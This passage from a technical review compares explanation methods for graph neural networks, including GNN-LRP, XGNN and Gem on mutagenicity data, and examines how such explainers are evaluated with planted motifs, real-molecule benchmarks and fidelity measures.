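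*A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) reports that a ring supports the activity of nitro and amino groups but is not a warning sign on its own. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) cites a list of 39 motifs linked to mutagenicity. Its own method found azides (chains of three nitrogen atoms) and epoxides (three-membered rings with one oxygen) as signs that a molecule is mutagenic, and the groups CF3 and SO3H as signs that it is not.

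### GNN-LRP: which atoms count together

Xiong and colleagues explained a three-layer GIN's prediction for one mutagenic molecule from the Mutagenicity dataset. They calculated the joint relevance of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen as

R_joint(C, N, O) = R(CNO) − R(CN) − R(CO) − R(NO) + R(C) + R(N) + R(O)

where R(CN), for example, is the subgraph relevance of all the carbon and nitrogen atoms. Subtracting the three pairs removes the walks within a single element twice, so the last three terms add them back once. Only walks that visit all three elements remain.

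Carbon and nitrogen had strong joint relevance, as did nitrogen and oxygen. The nitro group together with its neighbouring ring strongly indicated mutagenicity, which fits the chemistry.

Part of this pattern comes from the shape of the molecule, however. The oxygen atoms of a nitro group are bonded only to its nitrogen, so every walk between them and the ring passes through nitrogen. If a molecule has no other oxygen, the joint relevance of carbon and oxygen without nitrogen is zero whatever the model has learned. A walk in a three-layer model crosses at most three bonds, so one that starts at an oxygen gets no further than the second carbon of the ring. The relevance of "nitro group plus ring" is a sum over many such short walks, so it doesn't show that the model detects a complete ring.

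*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* compares two molecules with the same carbon skeleton, two rings that share a bond. Naphthalene is not mutagenic, but 1,4-naphthalenediamine, which has two amino groups on one of the rings, is. The top ten walks for the diamine, found with the approximate search AMP-ave, covered the amino groups and the ring that carries them. For naphthalene, the top ten walks covered parts of the carbon rings and counted as evidence against mutagenicity.

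The full set of walks also included evidence for the opposite class. Some of the diamine's carbons counted against mutagenicity, and naphthalene's shared bond counted for it. The naphthalene result is chemically plausible, because larger systems of joined rings can be mutagenic.

This pair is more informative than a single picture because, if the GNN classifies both molecules correctly, replacing the amino groups with hydrogen changes its prediction. This is evidence that the amino groups are important to the prediction, and it doesn't depend on GNN-LRP.

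Four other examples in the paper are less convincing. In one mutagenic molecule, the top walks passed through the nitro group. In another, they passed through an OH group on a ring, which the paper treats as mutagenic without citing any chemistry. In a non-mutagenic molecule, they ran along carbon–nitrogen bonds, and the paper's explanation is that these bonds are stable. But aromatic amines have carbon–nitrogen bonds too. Explanations this flexible could make almost any highlighted atoms seem to make chemical sense.

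### XGNN: what scores highly as a mutagen

Yuan and colleagues applied XGNN to a GCN trained on the smaller MUTAG dataset. When XGNN started from a carbon atom, the graphs it generated for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and NO2. Its graphs for the non-mutagenic class often contained chlorine, and the GCN always classified graphs that combined chlorine, bromine and fluorine as non-mutagenic.

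Yuan and colleagues took the rings and nitro groups as a sign that the GNN had learned real chemistry. But *RelEx* (2020) describes MUTAG as a set of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds (heteroaromatic rings include an atom other than carbon). If every molecule has an aromatic ring and a nitro group, the presence of either can't separate the classes. Wang and Shen note that mutagenic molecules tend to have more nitro groups, so the number of nitro groups could separate them.

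The target GNN averages its features over all atoms, so it may respond to the proportion of atoms in nitro groups. A single nitro group makes up 60% of a five-atom graph, but a typical MUTAG molecule, with 18 atoms, would need three or four to reach that proportion. A high score for the small graph therefore doesn't show that one nitro group is enough for a high score in a real molecule.

The graphs also leave out hydrogen atoms, so an amino group would appear as a single nitrogen. They don't record bond types either, so an aromatic ring looks the same as any other six-carbon ring.

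In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues tried different starting atoms and limited the graphs to five atoms. Carbon rings and nitro groups still appeared in some graphs, but no graph could contain both, because the smallest carbon ring has three atoms and a nitro group has another three. So the experiment couldn't have produced the combination of ring and nitro group that appears in the GNN-LRP and Gem examples.

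Some of these graphs contained chlorine and were still classified as mutagenic. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first experiment, because chlorine could lower the mutagenic score while other atoms raise it by more. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving molecules with chlorine more emphasis in training, but it would make sense to first test how replacing chlorine atoms in real molecules changes the predictions. *Global Concept Explanations* found a similar ambiguity in real molecules. It identified haloalkenes, which have a halogen such as chlorine next to a carbon–carbon double bond, as a concept for both classes.

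### Gem: which part is enough

Lin and colleagues show Gem's explanations for four molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset, each with 15 bonds. In the first two, both mutagenic, Gem kept a carbon ring and a nitro group. GNNExplainer found only the ring in one molecule and only the nitro group in the other, and neither was enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic". PGExplainer found the nitro groups, but the GNN also gave its subgraphs a low probability of being mutagenic.

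These examples suggest that the GNN needs the ring and the nitro group together. But Gem's explanation has 15 bonds, and a six-membered ring with a nitro group has only nine: six in the ring, one to the nitrogen and two to the oxygens. The picture can't show whether the other six are also important.

The third molecule is mutagenic but has neither NO2 nor NH2. Lin and colleagues report that only Gem found the part responsible for the prediction, but they don't name the chemical group. The user learns that the GNN uses something other than NO2 and NH2 to predict mutagenicity, and still needs a chemist to identify it. The fourth molecule is non-mutagenic, and the GNN gave Gem's subgraph a 0.82 probability of being non-mutagenic.

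### Are nitro and amino groups the right answer?

When Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer, they assumed that NO2 and NH2 groups are the reasons for mutagenicity, and left out mutagenic molecules with neither group. Lin and colleagues questioned this assumption by counting the groups in the dataset. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, by Tan and colleagues, adds counts for nitro groups attached to a benzene ring and gives totals of 2,401 mutagenic and 1,936 non-mutagenic molecules. The percentages are calculated from these numbers.

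| Group | Mutagenic molecules with it | Non-mutagenic molecules with it | Share of molecules with it that are mutagenic | Share of all mutagenic molecules that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO2 | 596 | 97 | 86% | 25% |
| NH2 | 501 | 251 | 67% | 21% |
| Benzene ring with NO2 | 448 | 83 | 84% | 19% |

According to the Gem paper, 32% of the non-mutagenic molecules contain at least one of NO2 and NH2, but by its own counts the figure is between 13% and 18%. Of the 1,936 non-mutagenic molecules, 97 contain one group and 251 contain the other. The total is 97 + 251 = 348 molecules (18%) if none has both groups, and 251 (13%) if the groups overlap as much as possible. The 32% probably comes from dividing 348 by the 596 + 501 = 1,097 occurrences in mutagenic molecules.

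Lin and colleagues' objection still holds, and the mutagenic molecules provide a stronger argument for it. At most 1,097 of them contain NO2 or NH2, so at least 1,304, or 54%, contain neither. An explanation of one of these molecules cannot highlight either group.

Based on these counts, a rule that labels a molecule mutagenic whenever it contains NO2 or NH2 would classify at most 64% of the dataset correctly. The GNN that Lin and colleagues explained was 88.5% accurate, so it must also use other information. An explainer that highlights something other than these groups may therefore be describing that GNN correctly, even in a molecule that has a nitro group.

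Tan and colleagues, by contrast, called the benzene ring with NO2 the only discriminative motif in the dataset. They argue that NH2 has little influence because it needs activation by enzymes, which the studies behind the dataset did not include. But they cite the 1991 paper behind the smaller MUTAG set, while their data are the Mutagenicity molecules, which Kazius, McGuire and Bursi published in 2005. In those data, NH2 is still a weak sign of mutagenicity, since 67% of the molecules that contain it are mutagenic, compared with 55% overall.

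The presence of a benzene ring with NO2 is also a poor rule for classifying the whole dataset. It would be right for 53% of the molecules, slightly worse than calling every molecule mutagenic. Tan and colleagues discarded the 2,036 molecules that break the rule, including 81% of the mutagenic ones, so it holds for all of the remaining 2,301. A GNN trained on those molecules is likely to rely on this motif, but we can learn little from an explanation of that GNN about one trained on the full dataset.

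Researchers still use the older assumption. *NICE* (2026) treats annotated nitro and amino groups as the ground-truth explanations for Mutagenicity.

### Why similar pictures are weak evidence

A nitro group and a carbon ring appear in examples from all three methods. Each method explained a different GNN, so these examples do not independently confirm one another.

| Method | Dataset | Target GNN | Pooling over atoms | Reported accuracy |
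|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | Mutagenicity | GIN, 3 layers | sum | 83.2% (test) |
| XGNN | MUTAG | GCN, 3 layers | average | 96.3% (training) |
| Gem | Mutagenicity | GCN, 3 layers | maximum | 88.5% |

The pooling step affects what a GNN can learn about nitro groups. If a molecule gains a second nitro group with the same surroundings as the first, sum pooling adds it to the total. With average pooling, the second group's effect depends on the size of the molecule. With maximum pooling, it changes nothing, because its features are identical to those of the first. So the three GNNs may all respond to nitro groups but follow different rules.

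The papers seem to use two different versions of Mutagenicity. Molecules average 16.9 atoms in the GNN-LRP papers and 30.3 in *NICE* and the paper by Tan and colleagues. The GNN-LRP papers also use 13 types of atom instead of 14, so their version probably leaves out hydrogen.

The examples are also few, and researchers chose which ones to show, as Yuan and colleagues say of their own results. Gem's explanation has 15 bonds, about half the number in an average molecule with hydrogen included, so it could contain a ring and a nitro group partly by chance. Kosan and colleagues compared explanations from several methods for the same mutagenic molecule and found that many of them included bonds outside the part they regarded as the true explanation.

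A fairer comparison would use all three methods to explain the same GCN, trained on Mutagenicity. Any disagreement would then come from the methods rather than from differences between the models.

### What each output can answer

Suppose a GNN classifies a molecule with a nitro group and a chlorine atom as mutagenic, and a chemist wants to know why.

GNN-LRP can show whether the walks through chlorine count for or against the prediction. It can also separate the relevance of walks that stay within the nitro group from that of walks that connect the group to the ring. Gem can't show either, because it returns a set of bonds without positive or negative signs. If Gem leaves out the chlorine, the chlorine may have counted against the prediction or had no effect.

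Gem's subgraph is easier to test than GNN-LRP's walks because chemists can run the subgraph through the GNN. They can't test a single walk this way, and they have to choose which atoms to keep before testing a group of relevant walks.

XGNN can't explain the prediction for this molecule, but it can find a graph unlike any in the dataset that the GNN also classifies as mutagenic. For example, a high-scoring graph with chlorine and no nitro group would show that the GNN doesn't need a nitro group to predict mutagenicity. To find out whether this affects real molecules, the chemist would have to look for similar structures in the data and check the GNN's predictions for them.

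## Testing explanations against a known answer

Researchers cannot check an explanation of a mutagenicity model against a known answer, because even the roles of the nitro and amino groups are disputed. They therefore also test explainers on tasks where they choose the rule that determines the labels.

### Planting a motif and looking for it

In the standard test, researchers generate random graphs, attach a motif to each one and let the motif determine the label. They train a GNN until it predicts the labels well. Then they run an explainer on the GNN and compare the edges the explainer scores highly with the motif's edges, which serve as the ground-truth explanation.

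Most explainers rank edges instead of dividing them into relevant and irrelevant ones, so the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

Suppose a graph has five edges. The two motif edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each motif edge with each non-motif edge gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The motif edge scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

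Top-k recall is the share of the motif's edges that appear among the k highest-scoring edges. In this example, the top two edges include one of the two motif edges, so top-2 recall is 0.5. Top-3 recall is 1.

AUROC can be high for a poor explanation when the motif is a small part of a large graph. Suppose 6 of 1,000 edges belong to the motif, and an explainer ranks 14 irrelevant edges first and the six motif edges next. Each motif edge still scores higher than 980 of the 994 irrelevant edges, so the AUROC is 0.986, but none of the top six edges belong to the motif. The area under the precision–recall curve is more informative for such graphs. It depends on precision, the share of selected edges that belong to the motif, so a large number of low-ranked irrelevant edges doesn't inflate it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists evaluation metrics as one of three areas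 with common pitfalls, along with the generation of synthetic data and the presentation of explanations.

Researchers who set k to the size of the motif give the explainer information that a user with real data wouldn't have.

Gem's explanations can be compared with a known answer because they give each edge a weight, and its developers later found that it did poorly on this kind of test. XGNN generates a new graph instead of selecting part of the input, so its output can't be checked in the same way. Wang and Shen argue that model-level explanations have no ground truth.

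### Turning walks into edge scores

GNN-LRP scores walks, but a motif is a set of edges, so researchers first have to convert the walk scores into edge scores. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* gives each edge the highest relevance of any walk that crosses it. Another option is to sum the relevance of all walks that cross the edge.

Scoring edges by their strongest walk can rank them differently from scoring them by the sum of their walks. In the three-node network 1–2–3, whose walk scores appear in the section on GNN-LRP, the strongest walk across either edge has a relevance of 2, so the edges tie. Adding up the relevance of the walks across each edge gives 10 for 1–2 and 7 for 2–3, but this counts the walk 1–2–3 twice because it crosses both edges.

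Either way, edge scores no longer show which edges belong to the same walk. Suppose two strong walks, P–Q–R and S–Q–T, cross at node Q. All four edges get high scores, and the scores would be the same if the walks were P–Q–T and S–Q–R. Edge scores also don't show the order of the steps. Taking the highest relevance hides evidence against the prediction, since an edge with one strong positive walk and many negative ones still ranks near the top.

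*Relevant Walk Search* ran this test on BA-2motif. It scored edges with AMP-ave, the approximate search for the strongest walks, and compared the results with edge scores from plain gradients, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer, and LRP in the input layer. AMP-ave needed the fewest edges to reach 100% recall. The comparison with the input-layer scores is the most informative because both methods start from the same LRP rule. It suggests that following walks through all the layers helps find the motif, even though the final edge scores don't retain the walks.

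### Recovering chains of infection

A better test for walks uses a task whose answer is a walk. *Relevant Walk Search* simulates epidemics among 1,000 people connected by a random directed graph. At the start, 2% of them carry the infection. In each of four time steps, every carrier infects each neighbour with probability 0.6, and nobody recovers. The simulation records the chain of people through which the infection reached each new carrier.

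The target GNN has four layers, one for each time step, and predicts who will be infected at the end. Trained on 80 simulated epidemics, it reached 82.51% accuracy on 20 others. An "oracle" given the rules and probabilities of the simulation reached 83.1%, so the GNN's accuracy was close to the best possible.

AMP-ave's top five walks had a recall of 94.22% for the true infection chain. No method could always rank the true chain first, because several chains may be possible and which one occurs is random. The fairest comparison is therefore with the oracle, which ranks the possible chains by probability, and AMP-ave came close to it. In one example, only three chains could have infected the person, and these were AMP-ave's top three walks.

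No other practical method returned walks, so the researchers built two methods for comparison by joining edges that integrated gradients had scored highly, and both did clearly worse. A simple baseline would have helped put the 94.22% in context. Of the roughly 625 walks that end at an average person, only about a dozen start at an initial carrier. Picking five of that dozen at random would find the true chain roughly 40% of the time. AMP-ave did much better, but the search is easier than the size of the graph suggests.

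This result applies to GNN-LRP's walk scores. *Relevant Walk Search* didn't test XGNN or Gem.

### When the GNN doesn't use the planted answer

All these tests assume that the GNN relies on the evidence the researchers planted. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) showed several ways this assumption can fail. When it does, an explainer that correctly identifies what the GNN used gets a low score.

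The GNN may use evidence other than the known answer. With two classes, it only has to recognise one of them and can predict the other by default. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a GNN made of decision trees, whose rules people can read directly. It was trained to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle, and it learned to recognise houses and treat cycles as "not houses". In an ordinary GNN, a bias term can produce such a default. The right explanation for a graph with a cycle would then highlight nothing, but the test's known answer is the cycle.

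The same model solved Tree-Cycles by finding nodes with exactly two neighbours, then nodes connected to those, without using whole rings. Explaining why it places a node in a ring therefore requires only the node's neighbours and their neighbours. In a six-node ring, these account for four of the six edges, so a perfect explanation of this model would have a recall of 67%.

The evidence may also be redundant, as in the Gem section's example, where either of two houses was enough for the prediction. An explainer that returns one house is right, but its recall is 50% if the ground truth includes both. If the ground truth includes only one, the explainer may score zero for choosing the other.

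A third problem is that the GNN may not have learned the task well. An explanation of its predictions should then include the irrelevant patterns it picked up, so scoring the explanation against the motif counts the GNN's mistakes against the explainer. Sometimes the architecture makes the intended solution impossible. For example, a two-layer GNN can't use the far side of a six-node ring to classify a node.

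Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts that Faber and colleagues also warn about tasks with trivial explanations. In BA-Shapes, every node of a house is within two steps of all the others, so a program that returned everything within two steps of a house node would find the whole motif, along with some extra edges, without running the GNN.

A high score can therefore be as misleading as a low one. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) demonstrated this with the MixMotif dataset, which lets researchers control how often a motif occurs with a particular type of base graph (the larger graph around the motif). The researchers trained one GNN on data without such a link and another on data with a strong link, which biased the second GNN. A good explanation of the second GNN should reveal this bias. However,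 PGExplainer's explanations hardly changed and still matched the motifs closely, so they would have done well in a standard test.

Image explainers have a similar problem. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers gave image classifiers random weights or trained them on random labels. Only two of the saliency methods they tested fully passed these checks. Many of the others produced much the same pictures as they did for a properly trained classifier. The equivalent check for a planted motif would be to run the explainer on an untrained GNN. If the explainer still finds the house, then finding it in the trained GNN is little evidence of what that GNN learned.

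Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement benchmarks that give the GNN less opportunity to avoid using the intended evidence. They are called "infection", "community" and "saturation" in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, which repeats each experiment ten times by default. The saturation benchmark tests how explainers handle evidence against a class. Integrated gradients on edges did best on the infection benchmark, ahead of GNNExplainer and others, so *Relevant Walk Search* used it as the main baseline.

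### Simple rules on real molecules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, kept the idea of a known rule but used real molecules. They took 50,000 compounds from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules, and defined seven yes-or-no tasks:

- whether the molecule contains boron
- whether it contains phosphorus
- whether it contains any halogen, such as chlorine or fluorine
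- whether it contains an indole, which is a benzene ring joined to a five-membered ring with nitrogen
- whether it contains one of the patterns known as PAINS, which often cause false positives in drug screening
- whether it has more than four rings
- whether it has a ring of more than six atoms

The benchmark also tests explanations of predictions made by default, when the target pattern is absent. If a molecule has no boron, for example, no atom explains the answer "no" better than any other, so an explainer should score all atoms about equally. Proszewska and colleagues give the explainer a 1 if no score is a statistical outlier and a 0 otherwise. If the pattern is present, they use AUROC to check whether its atoms or bonds rank highest.

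The table shows some of the results for a GIN, the most accurate GNN tested, averaged over the tasks. "Absent" is the share of cases in which the explainer correctly highlighted nothing, and "present" is the AUROC. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass.

| Explainer | Atoms, absent | Atoms, present | Bonds, absent | Bonds, present |
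|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (saliency) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Gradient methods were best at finding the right atoms but often highlighted something when there was nothing to find. GNNExplainer made this mistake less often, but its rankings were barely better than random. PGExplainer ranked the wrong bonds above the right ones so often that reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.63, second only to guided backpropagation.

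Proszewska and colleagues also average the two kinds of score, but the scores are more useful separately because the average gives a misleading ranking. An explainer that assigned every atom the same importance would score 1 when the pattern is absent and 0.5 when it is present. Its average of 0.75 would beat the best method in the benchmark, the plain gradient, which averages 0.67 for atoms.

Weak models are also a problem for part of this benchmark. Proszewska and colleagues say that the GIN's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) exceeds 98% on all tasks, but they report 92.9% for PAINS and 93.0% for large rings. Only 5.5% of the molecules have a large ring. If F1 is an average over both classes, weighted by their size, a model that always predicted "no large ring" would score about 92%. The GIN may have learned very little about large rings, so poor explanations on that task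 are weak evidence against the explainers. The boron, phosphorus and halogen tasks don't have this problem, since the GIN scored above 99.9% on each.

B-XAIC includes none of the three methods. It only tests explanations of single predictions, which rules out XGNN. It could test Gem, and also GNN-LRP if its walks were summed or otherwise reduced to atoms and bonds.

### Changing the architecture

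Some GNNs can learn the same task much better than others. On the indole task in B-XAIC, the GIN had an F1 score of 98.3%, compared with 88.3% for a GCN and 67.3% for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. An explainer that finds the indole in the GIN may fail on the GAT simply because the GAT doesn't recognise indoles.

Most earlier comparisons used only one architecture, so they couldn't separate such effects from the quality of the explainer. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) tested twelve explainers with eight architectures and six datasets for node or graph classification. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the study in January 2025. The architectures range from the GCN and GAT to MinCutPool, which suits graph classification better than node classification because it merges nodes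 into clusters.

This design tests whether an explainer does well in general or only on one kind of GNN. Longa and colleagues also examined which patterns each of the eight architectures had learned, instead of assuming that they all used the planted evidence in the same way. They limited the study to explainers of single predictions, so it doesn't cover XGNN.

### Signals planted in a gene network

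The shape of the planted evidence matters as well. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) tested four explainers on simulated gene activity. The nodes are genes, and the signal that determines the label is either a single gene (a "needle"), a well-connected gene with its neighbours (a "hub"), a group of genes that are all more active (a "pathway"), or a series of genes in which activity increases from one to the next (a "cascade").

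The GNN classified the test data perfectly in all four cases, which rules out a weak model as the reason for the differences. For the needle, the plain gradient ranked the right gene first every time. GNNExplainer did so in 90% of cases, and integrated gradients and LRP in 70%. For the other signals, Higgins and colleagues measured what share of the total attribution (ignoring signs) fell on the right genes:

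| Signal | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and LRP are better at recovering signals spread over many genes. The measure only partly supports this, because an explainer that put all its attribution on one gene of a pathway would score a perfect 1.0 while missing the rest. The results do show that integrated gradients and LRP gave less weight to irrelevant genes.

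They also compared several LRP rules. The gamma rule, which GNN-LRP uses, and the epsilon rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the shares stable, placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the right genes for the three larger signals. Two rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately, or ignore the negative ones, placed only about 55% to 67% there. On the needle task, the GNN in this second experiment was only about 80% accurate, and the LRP rules ranked the right gene first in 27% to 33% of cases, compared with 70% in the earlier experiment with a perfect GNN. We would expect this drop from Faber and colleagues' warning about weak models, although other settings may also have differed.

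Higgins and colleagues then trained a GNN on 1,222 real samples from a breast cancer dataset, using a network of known links between proteins. The GNN reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. They checked whether the explainers concentrated on four well-known cancer genes (TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC) and their direct neighbours in the network.

Which method did best depended on the measure. Integrated gradients concentrated attribution in these neighbourhoods most strongly, by factors of 4.4 to 11.2, compared with about 2 for the plain gradient and 1.6 to 2.9 for LRP. GNNExplainer's factors were all below 0.3. But when Higgins and colleagues ranked all genes and computed the AUROC, integrated gradients came last with about 0.3, and only the plain gradient did better than random scores, with about 0.6. Both results are possible if integrated gradients gave a few neighbours very high scores and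 most of the others very low ones.

Neither measure can show which explainer is right, because the real data have no known answer. These genes matter in breast cancer, but a GNN can detect cancer from other genes that change along with them. The study includes none of the three methods. The version of LRP it uses assigns relevance to single nodes, so the study tests the arithmetic behind GNN-LRP but not the way GNN-LRP assigns relevance to walks.

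### Judging an explanation by what it teaches a new model

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Zhang, Betala and Agarwal proposed a score that needs no known answer. They reason that the true cause of a label stays the same when the data change, while accidental patterns may not. If an explainer finds the true cause, a new GNN trained to focus on its explanations should do better on unfamiliar data.

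The new GNN learns from the usual labels with an added penalty. The penalty grows with the gradient of the GNN's output with respect to nodes outside the explanation, so training pushes the GNN to ignore those nodes. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative improvement over a GNN trained without the penalty:

EGS = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / accuracy without × 100%

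Both accuracies come from data that differ from the training data. If the ordinary GNN is 60% accurate and the guided one 66%, the score is 10%. If the guided GNN is 54% accurate, the score is −10%.

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of molecules and two synthetic datasets with planted triangles or pentagons. They sorted each dataset by a property such as molecular weight, divided it into four parts, trained on one part and tested on the others. With eight explainers and four GNN architectures, this came to 11,200 model combinations. They first guided GNNs with the known answers instead of an explainer's output. This significantly improved accuracy on the shifted data, which supports the premise of the score.

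The synthetic graphs come from ShapeGGen, a generator introduced in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022). In that paper, eight explainers were more faithful to the GNN when the planted motif was a triangle than when it was larger. Zhang and colleagues made their negative examples by removing one edge from every motif in a positive example. The two classes are therefore almost the same apart from the motif, so the GNN has fewer other ways to tell them apart.

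The score works for explanations that select part of an input graph. Gem's subgraphs already do this, but GNN-LRP's walks would first have to be summed over nodes. XGNN's generated graphs don't mark any nodes in the training data, so they can't guide training in this way.

The score can also be low for an explainer that accurately explains a biased GNN. In MixMotif, an accurate explanation would highlight the base graph. A new GNN trained to focus on the base graph would do worse once the link between base graph and motif disappeared, so the explainer would score low. An explainer that ignored the GNN and always returned the motif would score high. The score is therefore more useful to a chemist who wants to know what causes a property than to an auditor who wants to know what a particular GNN relies on.

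## Testing explanations by altering the graph

Researchers can also test an explanation without knowing the correct one, by altering the input graph, running the target GNN again and measuring how much its output changes. If the explanation is good, removing the part it highlights should change the output a lot, and removing everything else should change it little.

### Two forms of fidelity

Fidelity+ is the drop in the predicted class's probability when researchers remove the explanation from the graph. Fidelity− is the drop when they keep only the explanation. Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

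Fidelity+ = average of [p(G) − p(G without the explanation)]

Fidelity− = average of [p(G) − p(the explanation alone)]

Sparsity = average of [1 − size of the explanation / size of G]

Here p is the probability that the target GNN gives to the class it originally predicted for the graph G. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−.

Suppose a GNN gives a molecule with 20 bonds a probability of 0.9 of being mutagenic, and an explanation selects 5 of the bonds. Without those 5 the probability is 0.3, and with only those 5 it is 0.8. Fidelity+ is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, Fidelity− is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and sparsity is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Fidelity− is negative if the probability is higher for the explanation alone than for the whole graph.

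A coarser version of Fidelity checks whether the prediction changes, instead of measuring the change in probability. In the example, removing the 5 bonds changes the GNN's prediction but keeping only those 5 does not, so the molecule scores 1 on Fidelity+ and 0 on Fidelity−. Lin and colleagues reported Gem's explanation accuracy, which is 1 minus this version of Fidelity−.

Amara and colleagues combine the two scores in a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−. If Fidelity+ averages 0.6 and Fidelity− averages 0.1, the characterization score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72. An explainer with a perfect Fidelity− of 0 but a Fidelity+ of 0.1 gets 0.18, because the harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. Other researchers subtract Fidelity− from Fidelity+. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*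 (2026) uses this difference, averaged over several levels of sparsity.

Neither Fidelity+ nor Fidelity− penalises large explanations. An explainer that returns the whole graph has a Fidelity− of 0 and usually a high Fidelity+, although it has explained nothing. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of about the same sparsity.

### Adding and removing nodes one at a time

Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP with node flipping, which they adapted from a test that alters the pixels of an image in order of importance. Node flipping has two versions. In the activation task, they start with an empty graph and add nodes one by one. With a good explanation, the output should rise as quickly as possible. In the pruning task, they start with the full graph and remove nodes, and the output should stay nearly unchanged for as long as possible.

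They run the GNN after every step and plot the outputs. The area under the flipping curve is the mean of these outputs. In the three-node network 1–2–3 from the section on GNN-LRP, adding the nodes in the order 2, 1, 3 gives outputs of 2, 12 and 19, with a mean of 11. The order 3, 1, 2 is worse because it gives 0, 1 and 19, with a mean of 6.7.

Choosing the next node requires an estimate of how much each possible subgraph contributes. For an explainer that scores nodes or edges, the estimate is the sum of the scores inside the subgraph. For GNN-LRP, it is the subgraph relevance, which can include joint effects.

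Suppose node P is already in the graph. Adding Q would raise the output by 5, but only because P is there. Adding R would raise it by 3 with or without P. A node method that splits the joint effect evenly between P and Q gives Q a score of 2.5 and R a score of 3, so it adds R. A walk method counts the full 5 for Q, so it adds Q.

The one-at-a-time procedure can also hurt walk methods. If neither P nor Q is in the graph yet, adding just one brings no gain, so the walk method gives no basis for choosing either first. Schnake and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by occasionally choosing a node by its own overall score instead.

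The table shows their results for the activation task, where higher is better. The first and third columns of scores come from methods that score single nodes. The synthetic task is to distinguish two kinds of random graph that grow in slightly different ways. The values for molecular energy are in thousands.

| Target model | Nodes, gradient | Walks, gradient (GNN-GI) | Nodes, LRP | Walks, LRP (GNN-LRP) | GNNExplainer | Random order |
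|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GCN | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, GIN | 2.96 | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.92 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Synthetic, spectral | −0.87 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 2.29 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 19.34 | 19.95 | 19.58 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| SchNet, energy | 10.39 | 10.47 | 10.39 | 10.47 | 10.41 | 8.00 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
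| VGG-16 (images) | 9.46 | 12.03 | 13.18 | 14.04 | – | 7.90 |

On the activation task, GNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer on the synthetic GIN, 3.92 to 3.81, but lost to it on sentiment, 20.05 to 20.23. Both gaps are small. In each case, the lower-scoring method achieved about 96% of the other's improvement over a random order. On the pruning task, where lower is better, GNN-LRP had the best score for every model, including the sentiment model (20.12 against 20.37 for GNNExplainer). Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP "systematically the best method", which is true of the pruning results but not of all the activation results.

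The table also helps separate the benefit of walks from that of LRP. On the synthetic GIN, switching from nodes to walks adds about 0.3, and switching from gradients to LRP adds about 0.7. On sentiment, walks add more (about 0.5) than LRP (at most about 0.2), which makes sense because combinations of words, such as a negation and a verb, matter in language.

On SchNet, GNN-LRP gives the same results as the GNN-GI baseline, so the SchNet rows are only a comparison of walk-based explanations with node-based and edge-based ones. Using walks made little difference for energy but a larger one for the dipole moment, perhaps because the dipole moment involves longer interactions.

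### When the altered graph is unlike the training data

Fidelity and node flipping are both vulnerable to distribution shift, meaning that the altered graphs can look very different from the complete graphs the GNN learned from. The GNN's output may then change because the graph is unlike the training data, rather than because important evidence was removed.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the nitro group as an example. As an explanation of mutagenicity, it has only two edges, but the GNN was trained on whole molecules, so nothing in its training determined what it should predict for a nitro group alone. A correct explanation can therefore have a bad Fidelity−. Removing an irrelevant part of a molecule may also leave a remainder so unusual that the prediction changes sharply, which gives a poor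 explanation a good Fidelity+.

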